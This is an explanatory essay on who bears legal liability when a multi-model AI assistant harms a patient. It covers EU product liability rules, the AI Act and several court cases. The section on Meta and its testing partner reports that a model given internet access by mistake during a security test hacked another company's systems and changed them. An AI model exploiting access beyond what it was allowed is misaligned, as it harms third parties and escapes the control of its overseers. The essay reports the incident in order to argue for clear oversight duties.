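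When Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the site said that the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. Before a tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and rejected it. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

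The clinic would therefore be unlikely to succeed if it argued that the assistant acted on its own, or that the patient should have read the leaflet in the packet. The case is a weak precedent, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't deal with suppliers.

### Software as a product

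Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had been careless. Under strict liability, an injured person only has to show that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, extends this rule to software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

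Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them. A software update can be such a modification, so an integrator that replaces the model behind the medication specialist in 2027 might bring an older assistant under the new rules. If product safety law sets no threshold, a change counts as substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard.

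The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which explain its articles, treat AI providers as manufacturers and cover software that runs in the cloud. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm the product causes, which answers part of Matthias's argument.

The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, and a defence lawyer would surely try to use this. In a 2021 case about the newspaper *Krone*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a paper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. A reader had left grated horseradish on her skin for hours because the column mistakenly gave the time in hours instead of minutes. The clinic's patient was also harmed by following words, but the assistant generated them by running software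 on that patient's data, and according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". The patient has the better argument, though no court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

#### Who counts as a manufacturer

The integrator is the assistant's manufacturer. The model suppliers are component manufacturers, since the European Union's definition of a component covers intangible items connected to a product. The patient can claim from a component's manufacturer if the component was defective and made the product defective. The integrator is also liable for a defective component if it integrated the component or agreed to its integration.

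The clinic is normally only a user. However, anyone who presents themselves as a product's manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it is liable as one. A clinic risks this liability if it gives the assistant its own name and logo and mentions no other company.

A supplier has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the whole product or in the instructions the integrator gave it. If the integrator told the summariser to keep only the five most recent entries, the summariser's supplier could use this defence. The integrator couldn't avoid liability by arguing that a later model update caused the defect, because that argument is not a defence for software within its control.

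Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company's own ignorance is no defence. Researchers have documented for years that models leave facts out of summaries, so this argument would fail in the painkiller example.

#### What the patient has to prove

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider foreseeable use, the effect of other connected products and the particular needs of the intended users, such as a clinic's users, many of whom are ill. They also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, as when a smoke alarm fails to sound. If a company sells a validator as a safety product, an approval that let a dangerous answer through would count against the product, though a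 court would look at all the circumstances, including what the validator received.

A patient can't see the trace. The directive deals with this in several ways:

- If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it in an understandable form.
- If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
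- If the product is defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
- If proof is excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the patient shows they are likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. According to the European Union's recitals, the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove. Here the assistant's message, the diagnosis in the medical record and a doctor's report on the injury would probably be enough to obtain disclosure.

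The rules on disclosure cover evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company that deleted its traces before the claim no longer has them, so the presumption for non-disclosure may not apply. The patient could still argue that the missing traces make proof excessively difficult. It seems odd that a company that kept its traces but didn't disclose them should face a more direct penalty than one that deleted them, and national courts will have to decide how to handle this.

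The patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. It covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not a leak of the insurance number, which falls under the GDPR.

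### Where the new rules are already law

A directive binds governments, which have to pass their own laws to put it into effect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and that twelve other countries had draft laws. It found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its Act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

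On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Ireland had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on the same day that Austria had finished a consultation but had no government bill in parliament. Other countries may have finished between August and December.

The delay matters to patients because, under EU case law, one private party can't enforce an untransposed directive against another. An Irish patient might ask the court to read existing Irish law in line with the directive as far as possible, or claim against the state for its delay, but either is a much harder route to compensation.

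National laws also differ. The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so each country can set its own rules. Under the German Act, courts can order disclosure from companies that aren't being sued, such as a model supplier. A&O Shearman notes that these third parties can refuse in order to protect trade secrets, and that their failure to disclose creates no presumption of a defect. A German patient who wants that presumption against a supplier therefore has to sue the supplier. Reed Smith found that draft laws in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties". That might help patients there, but the directive doesn't expressly let countries change this threshold, so courts may have to decide whether the wording is allowed.

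The United Kingdom is considering a similar change. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October on treating software and AI as products, with a final report expected in late 2027.

### What the AI Act requires of each company

The EU's AI Act is a safety law enforced by public authorities. It gives the patient no right to compensation, but it determines which company must test the system, document it and keep records. Most of these duties fall on the provider, in this case the integrator. *Article 25*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

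According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The clinic could therefore become a manufacturer under one law and a provider under the other by putting its logo on the system. A clinic that bought a general office assistant and set it to answer questions about doses might also become a provider, with duties it hadn't planned for.

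CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including models, to specify in a written agreement the information and capabilities that the provider needs to comply. Recital 88 of the Act, available from Mishcon de Reya, also mentions technical access. CERRE observes that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act. For example, one company trained the model behind the clinic's validator, another wrote its instructions, and the result depends on both.

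Small integrators have difficulty getting a large model supplier to sign anything other than its standard terms. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement, in negotiations to amend the Act, to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. A provisional agreement can change, so anyone drafting a contract should check the amended text.

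The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A patient has three years to sue, so an integrator that deletes its logs after six months could comply with the Act and have no logs to show a court. The deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which partly protects against the moral crumple zone.

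Few of these duties apply yet. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval. The clinic's assistant would probably be in that group, because software that advises individual patients on treatment usually counts as a medical device.

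The delay in applying the AI Act's logging duty also affects liability. A court can presume that a product is defective if it lacks the logging that safety law requires. Until the AI Act's duty applies, a patient relying on that presumption would need to point to a logging requirement in another law.

### When the patient has to prove fault

If the clinic isn't a manufacturer, the patient needs another ground for suing it, such as negligence or breach of the treatment contract. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with such claims by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025.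 Fault claims therefore depend on each country's ordinary law.

German law may already favour the injured patient. It presumes a treatment error if the harm came from a risk that the clinic could fully control, and courts have applied this rule to faulty equipment. It is debatable whether a clinic fully controls a model that another company runs.

The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so claims rely mainly on state negligence and product liability law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the harm came from its design rather than from the ideas its characters expressed, a distinction close to the EU's between software and information. She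 also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective or what a component maker owes.

In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67 percent of the responsibility for a fatal crash to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone when his car killed a young woman and badly injured her companion. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

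Elish's theory predicts that the driver would get most of the blame, and he did, but he had also admitted to taking his eyes off the road. The verdict shows that the company that designed the automation can still be held responsible when a human clearly made a mistake. The same might be true of the integrator when a nurse makes a mistake.

### The painkiller claim

Suppose the clinic is in Germany and the integrator first sells the assistant in January 2027. Supplier A's model writes the summaries and validates the answers, and Supplier B's model is the medication specialist. The patient could consider four defendants:

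| Defendant | Ground for the claim | Likely defence | Evidence it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Negligence or breach of the treatment contract; strict liability if it presented the assistant as its own | It reasonably relied on the integrator | Medical record, messages, nurses' decisions |
| Integrator | Manufacturer of a defective product | The advice was information, or was as safe as people may expect | Instructions, settings, full trace |
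| Supplier A | Manufacturer of a defective component | The integrator's instructions or design caused the defect | Model versions, any request logs it kept |
| Supplier B | Manufacturer of a defective component | Its model received an incomplete summary | Model versions, any request logs it kept |

The integrator is the best company for the patient to sue because it has the evidence and is liable for the whole product, whichever component failed. The patient therefore doesn't need to know which model left out the line about kidney disease. Under the European Union's directive, companies that are liable for the same damage can be held liable "jointly and severally", so the patient may recover the full amount from any one of them. The integrator can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the clinic was careless too. It could argue for a reduction if the patient had been at fault,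 for instance by ignoring a clear question about kidney disease, but nobody asked the patient about it.

Suing the suppliers makes sense mainly if the integrator is insolvent or has no insurance. The patient would then have to show that a general-purpose model was itself defective, though the presumptions would help. That will be difficult if the supplier documented the model's tendency to omit details and told customers to check its output, although according to the recitals, warnings don't make a defective product safe.

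Once the integrator has paid, it can try to recover part of the money from the other liable companies. A causal analysis such as Shapley shares might help at this stage, along with a trace that is more reliable than each company's report on itself. National law decides how much the integrator gets back. Under the directive, the integrator can't recover from a software supplier that was a small company if the integrator had agreed to give up its claim. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues noted in an August 2026 update to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

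### What the suppliers' terms exclude

Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the injured patient. Companies can limit their liability to each other, and the business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 show what an integrator can expect. Both companies promised to defend business customers against claims that the service or its outputs infringed intellectual property, but made no similar promise for bodily injury. They also excluded most indirect losses and generally capped their liability at the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months.

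The promise on intellectual property had exceptions, including one for some claims that arise because the customer combined the service with other companies' technology. Any system that uses models from more than one supplier is such a combination, so the integrator should ask which claims the exception covers.

Both companies' usage policies also called for a qualified professional to be involved when a service gives people individual medical advice. The clinic's assistant sent the dose without professional review. A supplier could argue that the integrator had broken its terms, and OpenAI might seek compensation from the integrator under its own terms. Suppliers revise these documents often, so the integrator should keep a copy of the version in force on the day of each incident.

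A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* calls the company between the supplier and customer contracts the "squeezed middle". Suppose the integrator pays the patient €150,000, and a court attributes a third of that, €50,000, to Supplier A. If the cap is valid and limits Supplier A's liability to the year's fees of €9,000, the integrator recovers €9,000 and bears the other €141,000. If it also promised the clinic full protection, it can't pass any of that on to the clinic. Insurance may be the only practical way for a small integrator to cover the difference.

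### Meta and its testing partner

On 5 August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. According to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026), Meta said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the independent company running the test, had inadvertently given the model internet access. The model then exploited a security vulnerability in the other company's systems. The news site The Information reported that the model had also made changes inside those systems.

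Irregular called the breach the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and said that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* includes the same reply and, citing The Information's report, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Irregular had notified Meta of the breach, and Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

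Both statements may be accurate, but they leave out most of what the hacked company would want to know, including who was supposed to confirm before the test that the model couldn't reach the internet, who was watching while it ran, and whether that person could stop it. Meta's statement begins with its partner's error. A source told Gold that some tests allow limited internet access on purpose. This makes the check before each test more important, because an open connection is not obviously a mistake. Meta and Irregular may have settled these questions in their contract, but outsiders can't tell from the statements.

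The same fault had affected another of Irregular's clients. A tester that serves several laboratories should have to warn all of them as soon as it finds a fault in a shared setup, and the laboratories should ask for this in writing.

The hacked company couldn't claim under the new Product Liability Directive even in Europe, because only natural persons can. It would have to rely on negligence or other national law, where the question of who had which duty would be central.

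### Assigning duties before the system runs

Matheson suggests that life science companies start by establishing, for each digital element that matters to safety, who can change it, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act on a problem. The clinic and the integrator could do this as follows:

1. Name one person as the owner of each model and one as the owner of each handoff. The owner of a handoff must be able to see what the sender sent and what the receiver received, so it will usually be someone at the integrator.
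2. Write acceptance criteria that a test can fail. "The summary is accurate" is too vague.
3. Require notice of model changes, for example 30 days, and repeat the tests before the change takes effect. If a supplier won't promise notice, the integrator should request exact model versions and avoid names that can silently point to a new one.
4. Give the clinic a contractual right to the full trace of any run that may have harmed a patient, and agree on how long each company keeps its part. Three years is a sensible minimum for runs that somebody has already questioned, subject to the GDPR's limits on storage.
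5. Give named people at the clinic the authority to stop the assistant at once, without asking the integrator. Patients would then get a message that a nurse will reply.

For the clinic's handoffs, the result might look like this:

| Handoff | Owner | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Record store to summariser | Clinic's records manager | The record belongs to the right patient and is the latest version |
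| Summariser to medication specialist | Integrator's data engineer | No listed diagnosis is missing in 300 test cases |
| Medication specialist to validator | Integrator's safety engineer | The validator receives the diagnosis list with every answer |
| Validator to nurse | Clinic's head nurse | A nurse opens every flagged answer before anything goes to the patient |
| Assistant to patient | Clinic's medical director | No advice on doses leaves without a recorded verdict |

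If 300 test cases that resemble real records contain no omissions, the true omission rate is probably below 1 percent. Either of the two rows that the integrator's engineers are responsible for would have exposed the painkiller problem before launch.

The whole system can fail even when five owners have each checked one handoff and found no problem, which brings back the problem of many hands. Someone at the integrator therefore has to be responsible for the complete run, with the power to overrule the other owners, and someone at the clinic has to explain a failure to the patient. A named owner can also become a crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. An owner who reports that there is no time to run the tests should therefore have the right to delay the launch, and if a manager refuses, the record should name the manager.

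### Who ought to pay

An alternative to the present rules is to make the deployer strictly liable for harm. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended this for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. The patient would only have to claim from the clinic, which they already know and which chose to use the assistant. The clinic would also have a strong reason to buy carefully. But it can't inspect or correct the models, and liability caps may prevent it from recovering much from the companies that can. Small clinics might avoid useful systems, or buy from whichever supplier offers the best indemnity, even if its product isn't the safest.

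The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. His approach differs from negligence, which judges each party separately. In a well-known American formula by Judge Learned Hand, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

$$B < P \times L$$

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose incomplete summaries injure two of the clinic's patients a year, at an average loss of €30,000, so that the expected loss is €60,000. The integrator could copy the diagnosis list into every handoff for €5,000 a year. The clinic could have a nurse read all 420 answers each month, which at four minutes each and €40 an hour costs €13,440 a year. Judged separately, both are negligent. Calabresi's rule would put the cost on the integrator alone.

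The order of the precautions also matters. If copying the list prevented nine in ten of these injuries, the remaining expected loss would be €6,000, and the clinic would no longer be negligent for doing without the nurse. A court needs all these figures to find the cheapest avoider, and the companies have an interest in disputing each one, but the patient should not have to wait for the court to decide.

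Liability can be shared in two ways, which affect how much the patient recovers. Suppose three companies are each a third responsible for a loss of €90,000, and one is bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the patient receives €60,000. If they are jointly and severally liable, the patient receives the full €90,000 and the two solvent companies cover the bankrupt company's share. Suppliers object that a company with a small part in the failure may end up paying for all of it because it has the most money. This objection has some merit, but a supplier, unlike a patient, can protect itself by choosing its customers and requiring them to carry insurance.

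I would therefore let the patient claim in full from any liable company, and use Calabresi's test only afterwards, when the companies divide the cost among themselves. The Product Liability Directive already allows such full claims against manufacturers. It leaves the division of the cost to national law and to contracts, where the liability caps can put most of the loss on the integrator even if a supplier could have prevented it more cheaply.

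Compulsory insurance would ensure that money is available to pay claims, and an insurer could charge less for systems with tested handoffs and complete traces. Motor insurance works similarly, but car accidents are mostly independent. If thousands of clinics use the same model and an update makes it drop diagnoses, their claims will arrive together, and an insurer that assumed independence will have set aside far too little money. Some insurers have become wary of the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. A clinic should check whether its own policy, and the integrator's, contains one.
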